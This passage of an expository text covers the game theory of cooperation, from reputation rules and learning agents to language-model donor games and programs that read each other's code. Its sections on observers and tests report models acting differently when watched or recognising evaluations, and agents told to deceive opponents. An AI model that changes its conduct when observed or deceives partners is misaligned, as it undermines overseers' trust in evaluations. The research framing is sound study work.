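Suppose that helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. The player who is now the donor will later need help, and the next donor knows that player's score with probability q. Donors who don't know the score help anyway. Refusing then saves c now but loses b later with probability q, so helping is the better choice when

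q × b > c, or q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating is better than refusing only if q, the chance that others know a player's record, exceeds one third. At q = 1/2, refusing saves 1 unit but loses 1.5 on average. At q = 1/4, it loses only 0.75, so refusing is better. The condition resembles the one for direct reciprocity in the donation game, δ ≥ c/b, with q in place of δ, the chance of meeting again. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) note in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that q tends to be lower in large populations and sparse networks, and that gossip spreads reliable records only if people have reason to tell the truth.

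### Judging the reason for a refusal

The flaw in image scoring is that a player's score falls after any refusal, even a refusal to help a known defector. In the example with q = 1/2, a donor who refuses a defector saves 1 but loses 1.5, so would do better to help. The problem arises at every q. When q × b exceeds c, a donor gains by helping everyone, and when it is less than c, a donor gains by helping nobody. Image scoring relies on donors helping some recipients and refusing others, but a donor never gains by doing so.

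Players who help everyone therefore do at least as well as those who punish. If the players who help everyone become common, defectors can exploit them, much as defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players once unconditional cooperators have spread through it.

The remedy is to judge donors by whom they refused as well as whether they refused. The table shows four such assessment rules, as Chiva Gil (2026) defines them in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each entry is the donor's new reputation.

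| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

With the same numbers, a good reputation is worth 1.5 units. Under Simple Standing, a donor who meets a defector keeps a good reputation whether or not they help, so refusing is better by the 1 unit they would give up by helping. Under Stern Judging, a donor who helps a defector loses both the 1 unit and the good reputation, so refusing is better by 2.5 units. Refusing is also better under Shunning, but a donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation ends up with one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations can spread to people who did nothing wrong.

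Theorists have identified eight types of rule that can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. According to Vallinder and Hughes, under all eight, donors should refuse to help recipients with bad reputations, and a good donor who refuses them keeps a good reputation.

These rules need more information than image scoring does, because an observer must know the recipient's reputation to judge the donor. That reputation is harder to know without a shared record. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a model in which each person has their own opinion of everyone else, so two observers who disagree about a recipient can also disagree about whether a donor was right to refuse.

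### Learning agents that see reputations

Chiva Gil tested whether self-interested learners find these equilibria without help. In the experiment, 500 Q-learners met in random pairs for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Like the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, each Q-learner kept a table of estimated long-run payoffs. Each saw its own reputation and its opponent's, and a central system updated both reputations by one of the rules.

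The population learned to cooperate with good opponents and defect on bad ones under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under Image Score and Shunning. The calculation above would predict the failure under Image Score, because that rule gives a learner no reason to treat good and bad opponents differently.

Even under the successful rules, agents that discriminated at first competed with agents that always defected, and cooperation spread quickly only once enough agents discriminated. Stern Judging needed fewer discriminating agents than Simple Standing. Tit-for-tat similarly needs enough players before it can spread among defectors, but here the agents reached the threshold through learning.

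Earlier results were less encouraging. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which Q-learners started cooperating only if the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra internal reward. Chiva Gil found that cooperation depended heavily on the details of the learning algorithm. It was more likely when updates were partly random, or when their size depended on how often an agent had tried an action in a given situation. An agent has to discover the long-term value of a good reputation before defectors take over, and some algorithms do this faster.

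These results are preliminary and come from a short doctoral paper in which agents always saw correct reputations. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each learner sees its opponent's reputation only with probability q and treats an unknown opponent as good, as in the calculation above.

### Language models in a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes gave language models records of past conduct but no rule for judging it. Their December 2024 experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced.

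Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half chose how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount, and the roles then switched. No two agents met twice, and the prompt didn't state the number of rounds. Donors saw the share of its resources that their recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. This is roughly the minimum needed to judge whether a refusal was justified.

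Before playing, each agent wrote itself a short strategy. The six richest agents survived each generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. Over ten generations, strategies spread as new agents read and revised them, while the models' weights stayed the same. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process five times for each model.

The measure of cooperation was the agents' average resources at the end of a game. Since gifts double and recipients can pass them on, small differences in generosity lead to very large differences in resources over 12 rounds. The table shows what the average would be if every donor always gave the same share.

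| Share given each time | Average resources after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | about 5,400 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Claude was the only model whose resources clearly grew over the generations, and its average reached the thousands. Gemini's runs reached a few hundred units at best, and several rose before collapsing. GPT-4o never got beyond a few dozen, and its resources declined in all five runs.

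Cooperation developed in only three of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only above a threshold of initial generosity. This would fit the tipping points among Q-learners, but five runs are too few to confirm it.

It is also unclear whether the agents learned to judge the reasons for a refusal. The longer record did help, since cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents when donors saw only the recipient's last gift. But the one tenth-generation Claude strategy that Vallinder and Hughes print in full does not excuse justified refusals. Under it, donors give more to recipients who gave more and to recipients whose previous partner gave more. A recipient who gave 30 per cent to a partner who had given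 10 per cent would get about 13 percentage points less than one who gave 30 per cent to a partner who had given 80 per cent. Stern Judging would favour the recipient who had been mean to the stingy partner. Agents may simply have learned from the longer record how generous the population was, a possibility that Vallinder and Hughes also raise.

In CoopEval, by contrast, adding earlier partners' records lowered the models' scores, so more information does not always help.

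In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's average resources rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.3 per cent of encounters and GPT-4o agents in 1.7 per cent. Claude agents punished only a handful of times, in 0.06 per cent of encounters, so actual punishment can hardly explain their gains. The threat of punishment might explain them, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too. The gains might also be due to chance, because Claude's results varied so much between runs anyway.

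### Public scores and private choices

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation more directly. Five small open models played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers with public scores from −5 to +5. Each score counted the stranger's recent cooperative moves minus its defections, as in image scoring, so a model could not tell whether a past defection had been justified.

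Half of the prompts said the model's choice would be recorded, shown to future opponents and used to update its own score. The other half said the choice was anonymous and would not be recorded. The table gives the differences in cooperation in percentage points.

| Models | High-scoring minus low-scoring opponents | Recorded minus anonymous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained to reason | 53.2 | 11.6 |
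| Two ordinary instruction-tuned | 37.2 | 3.9 |

Both groups paid far more attention to the opponent's record than to their own. Cooperation through indirect reciprocity requires agents to protect their own reputation as well as discriminate between opponents. The difference between the groups is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because the five models also differ in developer and training.

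Jung and colleagues also had the models play 30 rounds against fixed strategies, some extortionate and some generous. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 points more with the generous strategies, while the instruction-tuned models hardly distinguished between the two kinds. The gap varied widely by model, from 53 points for Qwen3-8B to 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Qwen's gap rose to 80 when the prompt added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, so it evidently could reciprocate more than it did by default.

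Recording affected the models' choices, but it changed two things at once: it gave the models a score to protect, and it implied that others would see what they did. The effect could therefore come from concern for reputation or from a response to being watched.

### Pictures of eyes

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in people by using images of eyes or faces when no one is actually watching. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes an early experiment in which Bateson and colleagues hung pictures above an honesty box in a university tea room. People paid more for their drinks when the picture showed eyes than when it showed flowers. In laboratory games, some people gave more money to others when they could see eyes, or even three dots arranged like a face. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More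 Pro-Social* lists similar results for charity collections, recycling, litter and bicycle theft.

One explanation is that people inherited a mechanism that responds to signs of being watched as if their reputation were at stake, even when they know that a picture can't see them. Delton and colleagues used this evidence to argue that people's stated beliefs about anonymity may not guide their generosity.

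That evidence has since weakened. Several studies found no effect, including some with trust and ultimatum games and one with online donations. In 2021, *No effect of 'watching eyes'* reported a replication with 355 participants, enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in a similar earlier study. Neither eyes nor making choices public made people more generous, although participants whose choices were public said they felt more observed. The experiment casts doubt on the effect of eyes on generosity, but even real observation may have made no difference in that setting.

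A meta-analysis published before this replication had a more favourable result. It found that images of eyes reliably reduce antisocial behaviour, according to *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*. Such images may therefore be better at discouraging theft or littering than at encouraging gifts. The effect also seems to depend on whether people notice the eyes and whether being seen could matter in that situation. This suggests that feeling watched might stop some people from cheating a partner without making them kinder to strangers.

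### Do language models respond to an observer?

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether a language model believes it is being watched while it plays a social dilemma. Those that come close either change something else as well or measure something other than cooperation.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) isolated the effect of being observed, without using a game. In 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. The prompts said that the debate was being monitored by university researchers, unnamed observers or an automated AI system, that researchers were an audience but not monitoring, or that nobody was observing. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by 24 to 25 per cent when the monitors were human or unnamed, 22 per cent when the monitor was an AI system, and 18 per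 cent with a passive audience.

The overall difference between conditions was statistically significant, though not strongly (p = 0.031). Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones, based on a gap of only two or three points. The experiment shows that a sentence about observers can change how a model writes, but it does not show whether such a sentence changes how the model treats a partner.

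In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a social dilemma, a ten-round public goods game. In some groups, one or two of the ten were programs that always contributed everything. Agents saw what each member had contributed in public games, but only the average in anonymous ones. Contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round in the anonymous baseline, and making them public offset this decline almost exactly. But agents in public games also had more information about the others, and could have responded to it even if they didn't care about being seen.

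Hu and colleagues found that in public games with two fully generous programs, GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected the others to. They describe it as a chameleon that feigns generosity under scrutiny and returns to self-interest once the scrutiny ends. Their follow-up test, a single round with strangers, partly contradicts this. GPT-4.1 generally contributed little, but it contributed more if it had come from those public games. This looks more like a habit carried over from earlier rounds than a performance for an audience.

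*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It compared five games with visible contributions to five without, and agents in the visible games could overhear what others gave.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell an experiment from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns of this problem. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

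A model may also recognise a test without its output showing this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of 35 open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The signal was usually clearest slightly before the middle of the network, but its presence does not prove that it affects the model's behaviour.

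Cooperation experiments are especially prone to this problem because few users ask an assistant to choose between J and F for points, and the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks. A model that treats the game as a test of its ethics might cooperate more than it would in ordinary use, while one that treats it as an economics exercise might defect because that is the textbook answer. The direction of the error is therefore unknown and may differ between models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends narrowing claims about a model's safety when its behaviour in tests and in use may diverge. The same caution applies to cooperation rates in laboratory games, including the last-round cooperation of the larger Claude models.

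### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a suitable experiment, a model would play a series of donation games, each with a new partner, in which it could give up c = 1 point to give the partner b = 3 points. Experimenters would tell the model in its prompt whether later partners will learn its choice and, varied independently, whether a person outside the game who cannot affect its payoffs will read that choice.

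| | No outside observer | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| Later partners don't learn the choice | Baseline | Tests the effect of being watched |
| Later partners may learn the choice | Tests the effect of a record | Tests both together |

A model that protects its reputation to gain future payoffs should help more when later partners may learn its choice, whether or not anyone else is watching. The experimenters could also vary the stated chance that they will learn it. If later partners refuse known defectors, this model should help more once that chance exceeds one third. A model that responds to being watched should help more when there is an outside observer, even if no later partner learns its choice.

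All four prompts must give the model the same information about its partners, which the public games of Hu and colleagues did not. They should also be similar in length and vocabulary and come in many layouts, since Ye and colleagues changed some models' cooperation by more than 70 points by changing only the layout. Detecting a difference of 11.6 points, which Jung and colleagues found among reasoning models, would take about 290 independent choices per condition, and detecting a difference of 3.9 points would take about 2,600.

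Mentioning an observer could also lead the model to treat the game as a test, so the experimenters should run each condition with and without a statement that the game is not an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to produce a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Such statements may not work on other models. With open models, the experimenters could use probes to check whether the observer prompt also strengthens the internal signal for a test. If it does, the model might be cooperating more because it treats the game as a test.

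A more realistic version would put the same choice into ordinary work. For example, two agents might share limited computing time, and each could finish sooner by delaying the other. The gains, losses and records could stay the same, but the task would contain fewer clues that it was a game.

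## Agents whose partners can read their disposition

Partners can learn from an agent's reputation what it did in the past. Some can also tell what it is disposed to do, from a person's face and manner or from a program's code. This allows strangers to cooperate even if they meet only once and leave no record. How well it works depends on the observability of dispositions, meaning how accurately a partner can judge them before acting.

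### Frank's argument for a visible conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. Blushing can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage when other people need someone to trust.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to open a second shop but could never catch a manager who stole from it. Only a candidate whom guilt would stop from stealing can credibly promise to be honest, provided the shopkeeper can tell this candidate apart from one who would steal whenever it was safe. The honest candidate gets the job and the pay, even though being honest means giving up money they could safely steal.

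Frank extended the argument to other emotions in a 1988 book. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains the case of anger. Punishing a cheat may lose a person more than it recovers, so a calm person would let the matter drop, and cheats could count on that. Cheats are more careful with someone who will retaliate in anger, whatever the loss. Trivers had treated such emotions as regulating exchange between people who deal with each other repeatedly. Frank's argument also covers a single encounter, but only if the other person can tell in advance that the emotion will arise.

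Foresight about one's reputation could also discourage cheating, but Frank argues that guilt evolved because evolution modifies what already exists. People give present gains much more weight than future ones, a tendency that may have served their ancestors well in other situations, and guilt counters the resulting temptation to cheat by making cheating unpleasant straight away.

Some evidence suggests that people can read each other in this way. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let participants talk in groups of three for half an hour and then had them predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Their predictions were better than chance, although everyone knew the game was coming and so had a reason to seem trustworthy. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three more studies of this kind, reanalysed all known replications, and confirmed the result. Photographs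 seem much less useful. In one experiment, people who guessed from photographs whether someone had returned a favour could have earned more by ignoring the pictures and assuming that everyone had.

### How accurate recognition has to be

Judging partners correctly more often than chance may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In one example, agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defectors always defect. Cooperators judge each partner's type correctly with probability q and cooperate only with partners they judge to be cooperators.

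When two cooperators meet, both judge correctly with probability q² and earn 3 each. With probability q(1 − q) a given player cooperates alone and earns 0, and with the same probability that player defects alone and earns 5. Both misjudge with probability (1 − q)² and earn 1. The average is

3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q².

A cooperator who meets a defector earns 1 if it judges the defector correctly, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise, so it averages q. The defector earns 1 if judged correctly and 5 otherwise, so it averages 5 − 4q.

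| Player's average payoff | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 + 3q − q² | q |
| Defector | 5 − 4q | 1 |
| Cooperator, q = 0.9 | 2.89 | 0.9 |
| Defector, q = 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 |

If cooperators make up a share x of the population, they earn more than defectors when

x(1 + 3q − q²) + (1 − x)q > x(5 − 4q) + (1 − x),

which rearranges to

x(6q − q² − 3) > 1 − q.

Conditions are best for cooperators when they make up almost the entire population. Setting x = 1 gives 7q − q² − 4 > 0, so q must be above (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.63. Below that accuracy, defectors earn more whatever the share of cooperators. Above it, cooperators spread once they exceed a certain share of the population.

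| Accuracy q | Share above which cooperators spread |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | never |
| 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.70 | 42% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

Small improvements in accuracy matter most just above the minimum. Going from 65 to 70 per cent accuracy lowers the required share of cooperators by 31 percentage points. As with tit-for-tat among defectors, cooperators must start in sufficient numbers, because a lone cooperator gains nothing from being able to recognise other cooperators and sometimes trusts a defector by mistake.

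### Why some defectors persist

A preference for reciprocity evolves if people can observe each other's preferences at no cost, a result that Harris (2018) describes as a benchmark in *Preferences and Cooperation*. The example above also leaves out this cost, and its population ends up entirely of one type. Real populations contain both honest people and cheats, which Frank explains by the time and effort it takes to check someone's character. A teaching summary of his argument, *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, uses the example of defectors who are all born with a letter D on the forehead. They could then deal only with each other, and they would die out. Without the letter, cooperators have to decide whether checking is worth the trouble.

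Suppose a cooperator can learn a partner's type for certain by giving up k points, and cooperates if it doesn't check. Checking helps only if the partner is a defector, in which case it raises the cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1, before subtracting k. So checking is worthwhile when the share of defectors, 1 − x, is greater than k.

If checking a partner's disposition lowers a cooperator's payoff by k = 0.2, cooperators do better to check until they reach 80 per cent of the population. Where x is the cooperators' share, those who check earn 3x + (1 − x) − 0.2, while defectors earn 1, so cooperators spread from any share above 10 per cent. Beyond 80 per cent, cooperators do better to stop checking. Defectors then earn 5x + (1 − x) to the cooperators' 3x, so defectors spread until checking is worthwhile again. The population therefore settles at about one defector in five. Doubling k doubles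 the proportion of defectors, in line with Frank's conclusion that cheats are more common where character is harder to judge.

### Which preferences evolve

In these examples, each type of player follows a fixed rule. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the more general case, in which players can have any preferences about the outcomes of a game and do what is best according to those preferences. Selection, however, depends only on the material payoffs. A player who hates to exploit a cooperator acts on that feeling, but the points it earns determine how many offspring it has.

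Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would make all the players better off. Mutual defection is therefore unstable. If a few newcomers who cooperate with each other and defect on everyone else enter a population of defectors, they earn 1 from the defectors, as the defectors do, and 3 from each other, so they spread. When nobody can see preferences, the newcomers cannot recognize each other, and a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own move. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

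Their most surprising result is for the case in between, where each player independently learns the partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The newcomers cooperate only when they see that the partner is also a newcomer. They still earn 1 from ordinary defectors, and they earn an average of 1 + 3p − p² from each other, which exceeds 1 for any p above zero. At p = 0.01 the advantage is only about 0.03 points, and only in meetings between newcomers, but they lose nothing against defectors. A very small chance of learning a partner's preferences can therefore make mutual defection unstable.

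This depends on the information being perfectly reliable whenever it arrives, so occasional but perfect information can do more for cooperation than constant information that is usually right. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, replaced the rare but perfect signal with one that carries almost no information about the partner, and found that every strict Nash equilibrium is then stable, however often players receive the signal. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, since a player who alone switches to cooperation loses a point. The example with accuracy q shows why. At q = 0.9, a rare cooperator mistakenly cooperates with one in ten defectors, so it earns an average of 0.9 against them instead of 1. Nearly all its meetings are with defectors, so this small loss outweighs a large gain from its few meetings with other cooperators.

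Visible preferences are one of several things that can keep selection from eliminating cooperators. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from the literature that selection favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that people with a rare new preference almost never meet each other.

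### Defectors that imitate the signal

The usual objection to Frank is that a defector who looked honest would do better than anyone, because it would earn 5 points from every cooperator it fooled. If selection can produce a blush, it should also be able to produce a cheat who doesn't blush or who fakes remorse.

Suppose that cooperators still recognise each other 90 per cent of the time, but recognise defectors who imitate them only with probability d. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector earns 5 − 4d and the cooperators earn 2.89, so the defector does better once d falls below about 0.53. Defectors can therefore break up the population even if their imitation succeeds slightly less than half the time.

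Frank replied that an emotion only works as a signal if it is hard to fake. If faking were easy, people would ignore the signal and there would be nothing to gain by copying it. Collins is unconvinced, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy and emotions seem easy to fake. Cheats may fail to multiply because people eventually catch them, in which case reputation explains most of what Frank attributes to emotional signals.

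Selection can also improve both deception and detection without either winning. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* recounts Frank's argument that scrutiny should increase with the harm that cheats do, and adds that skill at manipulation should increase with the gains from cheating. With the usual payoffs, recognising a defector saves a cooperator one point, while fooling a cooperator brings a defector four. On this simple comparison, defectors have more reason to get better at deceiving than cooperators have to get better at detecting. Even so, most encounters in the resulting population could be cooperative, with a few ending in exploitation.

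### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

When two strangers have both defected, their moves don't show which of them regrets it. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, modelled agents that can tell whether a partner regrets defecting. Guilt in their model is an amount γ subtracted from an agent's payoff after it defects, and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

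The simulated agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, each following one of six strategies. Two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, never involve guilt. The other four start with a defection and differ in two respects.

| | Keeps defecting | Switches to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty whatever the partner feels | Unreformed, non-social | Reformed, non-social |
| Guilty only if the partner is guilty too | Unreformed, social | Reformed, social |

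An agent with social guilt also pays a cost γₛ to find out whether its partner feels guilty.

With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a reformed non-social agent that meets an unconditional defector loses γ points after the first round and then cooperates for the remaining nine. It ends with −9 − γ points, and the defector ends with 18. A reformed social agent detects no guilt in the defector, so it keeps defecting too. It loses only the points deducted for checking, and the defector scores 0. When two reformed social agents meet, each detects guilt in the other after the first round, and they cooperate for the remaining nine.

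For social guilt to beat the alternatives, it has to be expensive enough. If γ is smaller than the cost of cooperating, an agent does better to go on defecting and put up with the guilt. There is also an upper limit. Cimpeanu and colleagues worked out when reformed social agents earn more than unconditional defectors in a population split equally between the two. With n rounds, benefit b and cost c, the condition is

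γ + (n + 1)γₛ < (n − 1)(b − c).

With these numbers, the inequality becomes γ + 11γₛ < 9. Checking reduces a social agent's payoff the most, because the reduction applies in every round against a defector.

In populations where everyone can meet everyone, only social guilt evolved, and only when checking reduced an agent's payoff very little. Even then it did not last, because reformed non-social agents don't check, so they do slightly better than social ones and can replace them. Unconditional defectors then exploit the non-social agents, and social guilt can return. Unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat in much the same way.

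The results changed when agents dealt only with their neighbours. On a square grid of 900 agents with checking costs of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to about 8. Some non-social agents also survived because cooperative neighbours sheltered them from defectors. These non-social agents became common in networks where a few agents had many connections and the benefit of cooperation was high.

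Every agent in this model loses γ from its payoff each time it shows guilt, even if it keeps defecting. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes a type of agent missing from this model, one that fakes an apology and goes on defecting. Guilty apology was more likely to evolve when guilt was hard to fake, when apologizing lowered an agent's payoff by a small or moderate amount, and when agents dealt with each other for a long time. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Rosenstock raises the problem of fake apologies for AI systems. A chatbot loses essentially nothing by apologizing, and it is hard to say what would count as a verifiable loss for a machine, short of actual money. Designers could program the guilt modeled by Cimpeanu and colleagues into an agent, but its partners would have no reason to believe in it unless they could check the program.

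### Programs that read each other

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's source code, then chooses an action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one.

His best-known example is a program that compares its partner's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and earn 3 points each in a single prisoner's dilemma. A player who submits any other program against it, including a copy altered to defect, faces defection and earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium without repeated play, reputation or any concern for the partner.

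This approach is fragile because the programs cooperate only if their text is identical. An extra space, a renamed variable or a different programming language leads to mutual defection, even if the two programs would act identically in every situation. Players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. The mediators in the CoopEval benchmark achieve a similar result, but their method is less fragile because players hand their decisions to one shared program that everyone has read.

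In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the partner's code that the partner will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, by which a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. This reasoning can itself be proved in the system, so by Löb's theorem the system can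 prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates, even if the two programs' texts differ.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) considered a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two such programs defect on each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The same argument shows this when applied to the statement "both programs defect".

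Proofs are also hard to find for complicated code. A program could instead run the partner's program and copy the result, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the partner's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations always ends, after 1/ε programs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that choice, back to the first.

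At ε = 0.1, an unconditional defector earns 5 points one time in ten and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.4 compared with 3 for cooperating. If a partner instead cooperates with probability r, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r. Full cooperation then gives the partner its highest average payoff as long as ε is no more than 1/3, which means the program must have at least a 2/3 chance of running another simulation. The same threshold applies to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move instead of its simulated one and needs at least a 2/3 chance of another round.

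### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents rarely have full access to a partner's code, so Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied a setting in which each agent sees only a single number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. They proved that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

For example, suppose each agent chooses a threshold and cooperates when the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both agents choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.8 so that it can sometimes defect while the other cooperates, the gap adds 0.2 to the number every time. Both agents then cooperate 60 per cent of the time, the first exploits the second 20 per cent of the time, and both defect 20 per cent of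 the time. The first agent's average payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3, the same as before. Lowering its threshold below 0.5 would leave it worse off.

A cooperative equilibrium helps agents only if they can learn to reach it. Adrian Hutter reported in 2020 that reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other reliably learned to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma if each also accounted for how the other was learning, as LOLA agents do. They had much more trouble in the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues used fairly simple methods to train neural networks to cooperate when the only information they had about each other was a number measuring their similarity.

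### Language models that write and read strategies

Until recently, researchers wrote the programs in open-source games by hand and analysed them on paper. Language models can now both write and read them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read programs. They gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. They checked the models' answers by running the programs.

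The programs came from a public library, so a model might recognise tit-for-tat by its name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore removed the comments and, in the hardest version, replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original names, immediate answer | Original names, step by step | Meaningless names, immediate answer | Meaningless names, step by step |
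|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | – | 84.2 | – |

The last model reasons before answering anyway. Newer models have replaced all of these, and would probably score higher.

The scores above 80 per cent are not directly comparable with the 63 per cent that cooperators need in the worked example, because they measure something different. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both count as cooperative in this test, because neither defects on a partner that always cooperates. An agent deciding whether to reciprocate also needs to know how the program would respond to the agent's own code. Nobody had written these strategies to mislead a reader. Even so, the models had more trouble classifying programs that use randomness than classifying deterministic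 ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, write programs for each other to read. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the game with red and blue coins. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, both agents could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then write a new program. When the new program ran, it received the opponent's current code. The agents had one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it and use deception where that helps.

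Agents of all three kinds generally did best with a cooperative partner. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. When GPT-4o classified the programs, it found that most exploitation attempts came from deceptive agents, that only deceptive agents used feints often, and that cooperative agents mainly added defences against what they had seen. One deceptive agent wrote a program for the coin game that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing. The program modelled the opponent as greedy, although it could have run the opponent's actual code.

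The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. Reading code mattered more between matches, when agents revised their strategies. Only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

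Every match had ten rounds, so the agents could use ordinary direct reciprocity, and they did. This limits what the experiment can establish about program equilibrium. A stricter test would give them a single round, where only the partner's code could justify cooperating.

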